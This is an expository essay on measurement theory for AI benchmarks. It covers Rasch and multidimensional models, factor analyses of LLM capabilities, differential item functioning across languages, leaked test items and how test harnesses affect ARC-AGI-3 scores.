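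### When item curves cross

Unequal discriminations cause a problem that no choice of spacing can fix. Suppose item X has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and item Y has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2.

| Ability | Chance on X | Chance on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

The weakest system is more likely to get X right than Y, while the strongest is more likely to get Y right, which violates single cancellation. Stretching the scale moves the point where the order of the items switches but can't remove it, because each system's chance of success on each item stays the same. The violation affects only the order of the items, since a more able system still does better on both.

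The two-parameter model can still assign intervals, but not from order alone. If A's log-odds exceed B's by 1 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5, and B's exceed C's by 0.5, the differences on an item with a discrimination of 2 must be 4 and 2. The ratio of the two gaps is the same on every item, but only in log-odds, so the analyst has to assume the logistic curve first. Stemler and Naples, in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, describe a trade-off in which letting item curves cross brings more information into the ability estimate, but the scale may no longer mean the same thing for all test-takers.

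A third option is to rank test-takers without claiming to measure the intervals between them. In 1971 Robert Mokken published a nonparametric approach that requires each item's curve to rise with ability but doesn't specify its shape. A stricter version also requires that the curves don't cross, which gives the items a fixed order too. A ranking would often be enough for a leaderboard, but it would not support a claim that progress had accelerated.

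An interval scale requires more than curves that don't cross. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a summary of Michell's views from the Rasch side, treats rising curves that don't cross as satisfying all the cancellation conditions. The earlier table for systems S1, S2 and S3 is a counterexample. The item classes had the same order of difficulty for every system, and the systems ranked in the same order on every class, but double cancellation failed.

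Even the order may be less secure than it seems. Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen call Mokken's approach an unfruitful compromise. They argue that rising, non-crossing curves aren't enough to infer people's order independently of the items selected, and that only the Rasch model is enough. They also object to the statistic Mokken used to decide whether items form a scale, because it depends on features of the item set that are unrelated to his requirements. Their objection concerns inferences from a limited number of right and wrong answers. If testers can run each system on each item many times, they can compare success rates directly, and under Mokken's assumptions every item then gives the same order.

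### Michell's charge

The psychologist Joel Michell argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities, have never seriously tested this assumption, and hardly notice that they are making it. In his sense, an attribute is a quantity if its levels add up as well as having an order, so that the difference between two levels is itself a level. He says textbooks on item response theory typically list three assumptions: a single ability, local independence and a particular curve. When a model fits badly, researchers question one of these and rarely ask whether ability is a quantity.

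Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answered an earlier version of this charge. They agreed that it applied to the common practice of adding up item scores and calling the total a measurement. But researchers routinely test item response models against data, and often reject them. Such a test can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because it also tests unidimensionality and the shape of the curve. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regarded this as normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis by itself.

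Michell replied that a good fit proves little when researchers get it by discarding the items that fit badly. He wrote that, with enough effort, one can build a test to fit any model. Later evidence partly supports him. The Swedish mathematics items that Student and Read examined passed the usual checks of fit but violated the cancellation axioms more often than simulated Rasch data did. However, their study is the kind of test that Michell said was missing.

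Michell also specified that a comparison can provide evidence that ability is a quantity only when the stronger system attempts the harder item. If the stronger system attempts the easier item, order alone implies that it will do better, but order can't predict the result when it attempts the harder one. Michell would still consider evidence from such comparisons second best. He wants a theory of how people solve the items that explains what makes one item require, say, exactly twice as much ability as another.

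Borsboom and Mellenbergh also give a more philosophical reply. They and Michell are realists, who believe that abilities exist whether or not anyone measures them. They argue that, for a realist, measurement doesn't require additivity. For example, some of the most intelligent people might get an item wrong because they look for a more complicated answer than the one the tester wanted. The item's curve could then cross another item's curve, even if intelligence were a quantity and the item still gave information about it. They add that a tester is extremely unlikely to find a set of items with exactly equal discriminations.

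This seems right as a defence of measurement in general, but it weakens the case for equal intervals. If items needn't be additive, the cancellation axioms can't justify the spacing of θ, so the analyst has to justify the assumed curve some other way.

### The Guttman paradox

Michell argues that the Rasch model's apparent interval scale depends on error. In a Guttman scale, a person solves every item up to a certain difficulty and fails every harder one. In the Rasch model, people sometimes fail easy items and solve hard ones, and psychometricians usually attribute this to error. If testers could remove all the error, the Rasch model would turn into a Guttman scale, which gives only an order. Better observations would therefore give less precise measurements. Michell compares this to astronomers who think they can see planets around a hazy star, but find that the planets disappear when the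 haze clears and would then conclude that the haze had produced them.

The response matrix at the start contains a small example. Without system C, it is a perfect Guttman pattern:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Rasch model can't assign a finite value to an item that everyone or nobody solved, so items 1 and 5 drop out. A solved all three remaining items and D solved none, so they drop out too. Only B is left, so each remaining item is now also one that everyone or nobody solved. *No non-extreme persons/items*, a page in the manual for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, explains that such data contain only information about order and can't be analysed in the usual way.

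If we put C back, the Rasch model can place A about 1.6 units above B, even though A's and B's answers haven't changed. The distance between them has a finite estimate only because C solved item 5 and failed two items that more systems solved.

The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma denied that this is a paradox, and Michell (2014) defended the paradox against him in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*. For AI systems, the argument depends on where the randomness comes from. If a system fails an easy item because the testing software crashed, removing the fault improves the observation. But many systems generate text partly at random, and a 70% success rate on an item is a real property of such a system. Setting the temperature to zero would change how the system answers, not measure that rate more accurately. A tester could know the success rates of such systems almost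 exactly and still have all the information that the Rasch model needs.

### Kyngdon's objection

Andrew Kyngdon rejects the claim that fitting a Rasch model is representational measurement. He argues that the model lacks an empirical relation, like one rod extending beyond another, that could be mapped into numbers. Borsboom and Mellenbergh had already partly conceded this, because the model's additive structure concerns expected scores, which nobody can observe. They therefore argued for postulating a latent ability that explains the answers, instead of claiming to represent observed relations.

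Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten replied to Kyngdon in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They agreed that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint representation, but thought it could in principle, depending on what one accepts as an empirical relation. They said that what to accept is an unsettled philosophical question that can't be answered mathematically.

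The objection is stronger for people than for AI systems, which can repeat an item without remembering earlier attempts. A tester can therefore observe whether one system succeeds more often on a hard item than another does on an easy one. The result still has sampling error, but comparing two rods of nearly equal length by eye also produces errors.

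## One capability or several: tests of dimensionality

Most of the arguments so far have assumed that one ability accounts for a system's answers to all items. Dimensionality is the number of abilities needed to account for those answers. More exactly, it is the smallest number of latent variables such that, among systems with the same values on all of them, answers to different items are independent. A single θ can summarize a system if one variable is enough, but otherwise it mixes several abilities in proportions that depend on the items.

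### Two skills and one score

Suppose some items require only mathematical ability and others only coding ability, and all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Two systems take two tests of 100 items each, and a tester fits the Rasch model to each test.

| System | Maths ability | Coding ability | Maths items solved | Coding items solved | Single θ, 70 maths and 30 coding items | Single θ, 30 maths and 70 coding items |
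|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| F | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 82% | 0.76 | 1.15 |

E ranks higher on the first test, solving about 77 items to F's 68, but F ranks higher on the second, solving 76 to E's 61. Adding items in the same proportions would only make the tester more certain of both rankings. The example also violates single cancellation, because the systems rank in opposite orders on maths items and coding items.

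A multidimensional item response model avoids the contradiction by giving each system several abilities. With two abilities, the version in *Position* is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-b)}}$$

If an item has positive values of both a₁ and a₂, a system can make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other. Some tasks don't allow this. To work out 3 + 4 − 1, a system has to add and subtract, and skill at addition doesn't help if it can't subtract. For such items, *Position* describes models in which a system either has or lacks each skill and, apart from slips and lucky guesses, succeeds only if it has every skill the item requires. In another version, any one of the skills is enough, as when a problem can be solved in several ways.

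### How factor analysis works

Testers usually don't know in advance which abilities their items require. Factor analysis infers them from the correlations between tests. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, first rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then model system i's score on benchmark j as

$$z_{ij}=\lambda_{j1}\theta_{i1}+\dots+\lambda_{jC}\theta_{iC}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

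The θs are the system's values on C latent factors. Each λ, called a loading, measures how strongly the benchmark depends on a factor, and ε is variation specific to that benchmark.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. If the last two correlated at 0.70 instead, and the other correlations stayed the same, no single factor could reproduce all six correlations, so the analyst would need a second factor.

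The two-parameter model has almost the same form as a factor model. Qu and colleagues write the log-odds of a correct answer as the item's discrimination times the system's ability, plus a constant for the item. The discrimination acts as a loading, but on log-odds instead of scores.

Different sets of factors can fit the same data equally well because, as Maimon and colleagues note, loadings are fixed only up to rotation. For example, a "maths" factor and a "language" factor fit exactly as well as a "general" factor and a "maths rather than language" factor. The name an analyst gives a factor therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of axes.

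To decide how many factors to keep, analysts look at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance a component accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Horn's parallel analysis keeps those with larger eigenvalues than random data of the same size would produce.

### How many factors studies have found

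Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs all systems through the same tests. The scores covered 421 configurations, many of them the same system at different effort settings, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, and parallel analysis kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reached the same result with other data from Artificial Analysis. So did *AGC-Bench* (2026) with tests of creativity, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, with well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

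Other studies kept more factors. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) kept five when analyzing 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Maimon and colleagues kept eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

| Study | Systems | Tests | Factors kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
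| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 1 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance, largest factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | about 85%, all eight together |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule used to choose it. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a target of explaining 85% of the variance. With 60 systems and 44 tasks, purely random scores would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule gives little protection against noise. They report that the factors stay stable when they vary the tasks and systems, and they present eight factors as a useful level of detail, not as the one correct number.

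The choice of link function also affects how dominant the first factor appears. When Kearns analysed raw accuracies, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. After he converted accuracies to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns expected the dominant factor to disappear once the model included each system's parameter count. But the log-odds version without parameter counts produced nearly the same split, so the change came from the link function. In Zhu's data, log-odds had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share of the shared variance from 75% to 92%.

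Earlier work had supported both answers. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and Hao (2023) found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling across 29 systems and 27 tasks. According to Kearns, their model fitted poorly by the usual standards, and they attributed this to the small sample. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance among 591 systems on twelve tests. They had first tried to sort the tests by a standard theory of human abilities, but couldn't get an acceptable fit.

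### Correlation without a common cause

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain it. Krakauer says the first component of human test scores typically explains 40–60% of the variance, well below most of the figures for AI systems. He also distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of correlated scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them, and benchmark correlations establish only psychometric g.

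Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's could arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests then share 36 skills on average and correlate at about 0.6. For twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 63% of the variance, close to Ilić and Gignac's figure, although no skill affects every test.

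Two later theories explain the correlations differently. In mutualism, separate abilities help each other develop, as reading helps someone learn history. In process overlap theory, each test draws on several processes, and different tests share some of them.

For AI systems, Krakauer adds explanations that have no close human parallel. Developers train most language models on overlapping text from the internet, design each system to improve on the last, and tune their systems for known benchmarks. A company that spends more on data for mathematics probably also spends more on data for coding, which would make the two scores rise together even if the underlying abilities were unrelated.

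### Differences between systems, parts within a system

Factor analysis can detect an ability only if systems differ in it. If every system in the sample reads English equally well, reading English won't appear as a factor, even though every system would fail most items without it. Rating what each item demands, as ADeLe does on 18 scales, avoids this limitation.

A single factor does not imply a single mechanism. If two separate mechanisms always improve together as developers build larger systems, their effects are perfectly correlated and factor analysis finds one factor. Testing arrangements can also produce an extra factor. If some developers give their systems a calculator and others don't, the scores may show a separate arithmetic factor.

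For the same reason, correlations across systems don't reliably predict the effects of changing one system. Systems that are better at coding may generally be better at creative writing, yet extra training on code could still make each system's writing worse. Burnell and Hao warn that a change that improves one ability might impair others. To learn about the parts of a system, researchers have to change it, for example by training it on one skill or disabling some components, and see which scores change.

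### Changing the sample

The factors also depend on which systems and benchmarks are in the sample. Zhu extracted three factors to study the pattern of loadings, although parallel analysis supported only one. The first factor accounted for 75% of the shared variance among the 96 configurations. When Zhu kept only one configuration per base system, which removed just seven rows, that share rose to 90%.

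Krakauer grouped systems by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight systems from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He suggests that AI systems are becoming more specialized, but acknowledges that four systems are too few to confirm it. With random scores for four systems on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 63% of the variance. Systems released within a few months of each other also tend to be closer in overall ability, and this narrower range by itself lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

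Krakauer also infers specialization from what remained after he removed the first component from five benchmarks: seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. But with five benchmarks of similar remaining variance, the average would be about −0.25 whether or not systems specialize, because the benchmarks all had nearly equal weights in that component. Each system's remainders therefore add up to roughly zero, so a system that is above its expected score on one benchmark must be below it on others.

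Two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated. MATH and GPQA Diamond, the harder pair, went together, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, the easier pair. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution. The pairs could also reflect difficulty. Scores on easier benchmarks level off near 100% while scores on harder ones are still rising, and a linear factor model may need a second factor to fit that curve.

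### Scale and release date

A common factor can arise solely because abilities improve with training computation. Suppose two abilities each equal the logarithm of a system's training computation plus some independent variation. If the logarithm has four times the variance of the independent variation, the abilities correlate at 0.8 across all systems but at zero among systems trained with the same amount of computation.

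This makes it hard to interpret the correlations that Truong and colleagues report between abilities estimated on different benchmarks. The correlation between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge was 0.99, and most of their ten pre-training benchmarks correlated strongly with each other. The exception was BoolQ, a noisy benchmark with two answer options. They treat a high correlation as evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing. But the systems ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and ability on all ten benchmarks rose with the logarithm of computation, so scale alone could have produced much of the agreement. A stricter test would compare only systems of the same size trained on different data mixtures.

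In a separate set of 12 systems, abilities on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, a mathematics competition, correlated at 0.80. Even at that correlation, if the two abilities are normally distributed, two randomly chosen systems will rank in opposite orders on them about 20% of the time. At a correlation of 0.99, this happens about 5% of the time.

Several studies have tried to remove scale or a related influence statistically and see how much of the common factor is left.

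| Study | What it controlled for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | parameter count | average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | release date | variance explained by first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | first factor's share of shared variance | 75% | 60% |
| *AGC-Bench* | fluid reasoning | variance explained by first factor | 82% | 77% |

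(Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.)

The common factor shrank each time but remained large. Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. The remaining factor may still partly reflect scale, because two systems with the same parameter count or release date can differ greatly in training computation. But newer systems are often more capable, so removing the effect of release date also removes some of the capability that testers want to measure.

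Systems also inherit strengths from the base system they were built on. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base system as a common cause of benchmark scores, controls for it, and models performance with a few latent factors that influence one another. This model is closer to mutualism than to a single general ability, though the direction of influence depends on the model's causal assumptions.

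### Unequal preparation

Differences in training can also make one ability look like several. If one developer trained its system on questions like those in a benchmark and another didn't, the benchmark partly measures preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by giving 61 systems the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before evaluating them on it. Rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks, and a single factor reproduced the table of scores almost completely.

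*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) obtained a similar result on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, without using training data from the benchmarks. So some of the extra factors in ordinary benchmark data probably come from unequal preparation. But the single factor that remains after equal training could be scale, because larger systems may gain more from the same training. Someone choosing a system also still needs to know what it can do without the extra training, if they plan to use it as it is.

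### Prediction as a second test

Zhu also asked whether several factors predict scores better than one overall index. He held out four benchmarks of economically useful work one at a time, including GDPval, which tests professional tasks. He predicted each from the other eleven benchmarks and compared predictions based on their average with predictions based on three factors.

The average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and on average the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. The average predicted better than the three factors when used with methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

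Parallel analysis had found only one factor in the same data, but a dominant factor makes smaller ones hard to detect. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed almost two thirds of that remainder to exceed the random-data threshold of 1.57, but it was 0.91. Parallel analysis can therefore keep one factor even when smaller differences between systems are real and useful for prediction.

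These smaller differences matter most when choosing between the leading systems in a given month. Those systems have similar release dates and often similar scale, so the comparison excludes much of what produces the general factor. Their order is therefore more likely to depend on the mix of items, as it did for E and F.

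## Measurement invariance: whether a scale means the same for every system

Even when a single ability accounts for the answers within a group of systems, an item may be harder for another group of the same ability. Measurement invariance is the requirement that this doesn't happen. If X is 1 for a right answer and G is a group of systems or a test condition, the requirement is that, for every ability θ,

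$$P(X=1\mid\theta,G)=P(X=1\mid\theta)$$

A scale is invariant if, once a system's ability is known, the predicted chance of success does not also depend on factors such as the language of the prompt, the developer of the system or the software around it. *Position* calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

An item that violates the requirement shows differential item functioning (DIF). DIF is uniform if the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every ability level, and non-uniform if the item's discrimination also differs between the groups. *Position* also describes a weaker requirement, metric invariance, under which each item depends equally strongly on the attribute in both groups but may be easier in one of them. Testers can then compare differences within each group, but not one group's level with the other's.

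### An item that is harder in translation

Suppose systems with an ability of 0 solve an item 70% of the time in English and 45% of the time in Swahili. In the Rasch model, the item's difficulty is then −0.85 in English and 0.20 in Swahili, a shift of 1.05.

Suppose one developer tests system A on 20 such items in English, and another tests system B on the same items in Swahili. Both systems have an ability of 0. The table shows the results if an analyst uses the English difficulties for both.

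| Items that are harder in Swahili | A's expected score | B's expected score | B's estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 13.75 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 14 | 11.5 | −0.55 |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | −1.05 |

One bad item has little effect, but ten put B more than half a unit behind an equally able system. As with the tests of maths and coding, adding items in the same proportions would only make the analyst more confident in a false ranking. If both developers had used Swahili, the shift would have affected A and B equally.

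The last row shows a limit on all tests for DIF. If every item is harder for B by 1.05, B's answers look exactly as they would if the items had stayed the same and B had an ability of −1.05. Analysts can't distinguish the two explanations from the data, so they have to assume that some items haven't shifted.

### How analysts test and link items

Truong and Koyejo describe a standard check, the Mantel-Haenszel test. The analyst sorts systems into bands by total score, so that each band contains systems of similar ability. In each band, a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers to the item in one group, c and d are the numbers in the other, and N is their total. The combined odds ratio is

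$$\alpha=\frac{\sum ad/N}{\sum bc/N}$$

A ratio of 1 means no uniform DIF. In their example, Truong and Koyejo flag items with a ratio above 1.5 or below 1/1.5. The translated item has a ratio of about 2.9, so it would probably be flagged. But with 100 systems in each group, roughly one sound item in six would also cross the threshold by chance. The total score is also a problem because it includes the suspect items. If many of them favour English, the bands will match systems of unequal ability, and sound items will seem to favour Swahili.

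Another method is to fit an item response model to each group separately and link the two scales through anchors, items that the analyst assumes haven't shifted. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the English fit, and −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 in the Swahili fit. Each fit sets the average ability to 0, so the constant difference of 0.6 means that the systems' average ability is 0.6 lower in Swahili. The analyst subtracts 0.6 from every Swahili difficulty. An item at 0.5 in English and 2.1 in Swahili then has a corrected Swahili difficulty of 1.5, so it has shifted by 1. In the two-parameter model, the analyst also has to match the units of the two scales.

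The same method can link two different tests that share some items.

### Item parameters in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied these methods to two translated benchmarks. They ran 102 systems on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 systems on 400 Global MMLU questions in each of seven languages. All the systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading systems. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately to each language. For Global MMLU, they also fitted them separately to each of six subject areas.

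The table shows how well the items' ranks on each parameter agreed between pairs of languages.

| Parameter | Average correlation, MGSM | Average correlation, Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

On MGSM, item difficulties correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Item discriminations hardly correlated between languages. Sampling noise is probably not the main reason, because discriminations estimated from two separate halves of the systems agreed strongly within each language.

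This affects anyone who shortens a benchmark in one language and reuses the selection in another. Dhar and colleagues kept the more informative half of the items and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the full ranking in the second language. On Global MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 when they selected items with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. On MGSM, it was about 0.95 or higher with all three. Selecting items by their average accuracy worked as well as the Rasch model.

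The anchors for the differential item functioning (DIF) test were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. The remaining items were compared with their English versions. On MGSM, 48.3% of these items had shifted significantly, with languages ranging from 34% to 63%. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, and the range was 21% to 69%. Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

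The average size of the shift was 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU, so the invented item's 1.05 is not extreme. Noise inflates these averages, since even an item that hasn't shifted will usually have a nonzero estimate. Noise may also explain why fewer items reached significance on Global MMLU despite the larger average. The anchors absorb any change in difficulty that all items share, so the remaining shifts go in both directions and partly cancel in a total score. They are less likely to cancel in an adaptive test of ten items.

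Dhar and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in particular items, which developers could translate again or remove.

### Types of system, prompts and people

Land and Bikel's audit of benchmarks gives some evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) between types of system. They kept the item parameters fixed and re-estimated each system's ability on each subset of items. The six reward models did better than their own average on items about people's preferences between answers, and worse on factual multiple-choice items. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. A reward model and an ordinary language model with the same overall ability (θ) therefore have different chances of solving the same factual item.

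An extra ability that some items require can produce this pattern, so DIF doesn't always mean that an item is faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests covered by design. Removing every such item would make the test fairer in one sense but narrower than its designers intended.

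Much of the evidence on whether scores stay the same across prompts comes from questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites studies in which translating an item changed scores by 5–20% and rewording the prompt gave the same system an almost opposite personality profile. Capability tests may be less sensitive, because a system that knows the right answer can rely on that knowledge however the tester words the question.

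Invariance between people and AI systems can also fail on questionnaires, as *Position* demonstrates with a personality test. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 language models answered workplace surveys in the role of given personas. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales failed a standard test of whether they measure different things. One reason was that a system given a "hardworking" persona tended to agree with positive statements on every subscale. Such a system's score on a subscale can't mean the same thing as the score of a person who distinguishes between the statements.

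Researchers have also used language models in place of students to estimate how hard exam questions are. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), this can reproduce the order of difficulty but get the values wrong. In one case, the root-mean-square error was 1.90 on questions whose difficulties for people ranged only from −2 to 2. If the difficulties were evenly spread over that range, guessing 0 for every question would have given an error of about 1.15. On a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions, ten language models made the questions look systematically easier than they were for students. Linking would remove a constant error of that kind, but not errors that vary from question to question.

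Differences between people and AI systems can also be temporary. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles chose tasks that people found easy and AI systems found hard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. The results page of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, now lists several AI systems at 98.5% on that version.

### Leaked items and chains of tests

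When an item leaks into training data, it becomes easier for the systems that memorize it, without any gain in capability. If only some systems have seen the item, it shows DIF between those systems and the rest. Truong and Koyejo suggest looking for such items with a statistic called outfit. For N systems, it is

$$\text{Outfit}=\frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(X-P)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

where P is the chance of success that the Rasch model predicts for each system. The expected value is 1, and values above 1.3 suggest a problem. Suppose a system with an ability of −2 solves an item with a difficulty of 2. The model gives it a 1.8% chance, so this one answer contributes about 55 to the sum. Among 100 systems, that is enough to raise the outfit from 1 to about 1.5.

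In Truong and Koyejo's simulation, 30 of 150 systems had memorized five of the 25 items, and those items had inflated outfit statistics. But a lucky guess on a hard multiple-choice item also inflates outfit. And if every system has memorized an item, it fits the measurement model as an easy item, so outfit doesn't detect the memorization.

Comparing scores on public and private items can help detect whether public items leaked into a model's training data, provided the two sets are equally hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC-AGI, and 7.8% on its semi-private tasks. Leakage could produce such a gap, but the public tasks could also be easier.

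Leaks do more damage when they affect anchors, the shared items that link one test to another. Suppose a tester links this year's test to last year's through ten anchors, and three have leaked and become 2 units easier for the new systems. The average shift is then wrong by 0.6, so every new system appears 0.6 more able than it is, even on the unleaked items. Using the median shift would avoid the error here, because the other seven anchors give the same shift.

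Errors can also build up along a chain of tests. Schools may use vertical scaling to link a test for eight-year-olds to one for nine-year-olds, and so on up to the oldest pupils. In the 1980s, American researchers found that the resulting growth curves depended on the scaling method. The gap between strong and weak pupils widened with age under an older method developed by Louis Thurstone, but could narrow under item response theory.

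If each link in a chain of nine has an independent standard error of 0.1, the whole chain has a standard error of 0.3. If each link is instead biased by 0.1 in the same direction, the total bias is 0.9. The content also changes along the chain, for example from arithmetic to algebra, so the top of the scale may measure a different ability from the bottom. Analysts face the same risks when they join easy AI benchmarks to harder ones, as Epoch AI has to do when the set of benchmarks in its index changes.

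### The test setup as part of the instrument

ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, and a system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A program called a harness passes each game state to the system and sends the system's moves back to the game.

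In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The table compares it with two other systems. The adapted figures come from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't list the harness, but they are far above the standard scores.

| System | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
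| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads with the standard harness and Astra with the adapted one. Astra's lead of about 2 points might disappear with repeated runs, but the gains from adaptation clearly differ. Argon gained 48 points and Fable gained 17. The gains still differ in log-odds (3.7 and 2.3), which account for the ceiling at 100%. So no single correction for the harness would put the two sets of scores on the same scale.

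The harnesses differ in what a system can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, the oldest part of the record. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it raised the score on public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%.

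In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised the score further, to 95.35%, without changing the system's weights. Their harness had the system write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. They also reran the games that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result for each, which accounts for some of the gain.

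The harness changes how much reasoning seems to matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares several reasoning settings for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. With the standard harness, the score was 62.7% at the maximum setting, 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at the "low" setting. With the adapted harness, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester who used only the adapted harness would conclude that reasoning made almost no difference.

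According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers it fair to test models with general settings that any customer can use, but not with harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledges that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

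ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. Scores from the standard harness can be used to compare systems through the same minimal interface, and scores from the adapted one show what a system can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run code. ARC Prize treats the score from that setup as the joint performance of the system and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

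A system's score can depend on the test harness as well as on the system. For example, a harness that deletes a system's reasoning puts systems that depend on that reasoning at a disadvantage. Using the same interface for every system doesn't make it neutral, just as an English prompt isn't neutral for systems trained mainly in other languages. Truong and Koyejo give each combination of system and surrounding software its own row in the response matrix, warning that an ability estimate otherwise reflects the software as well.

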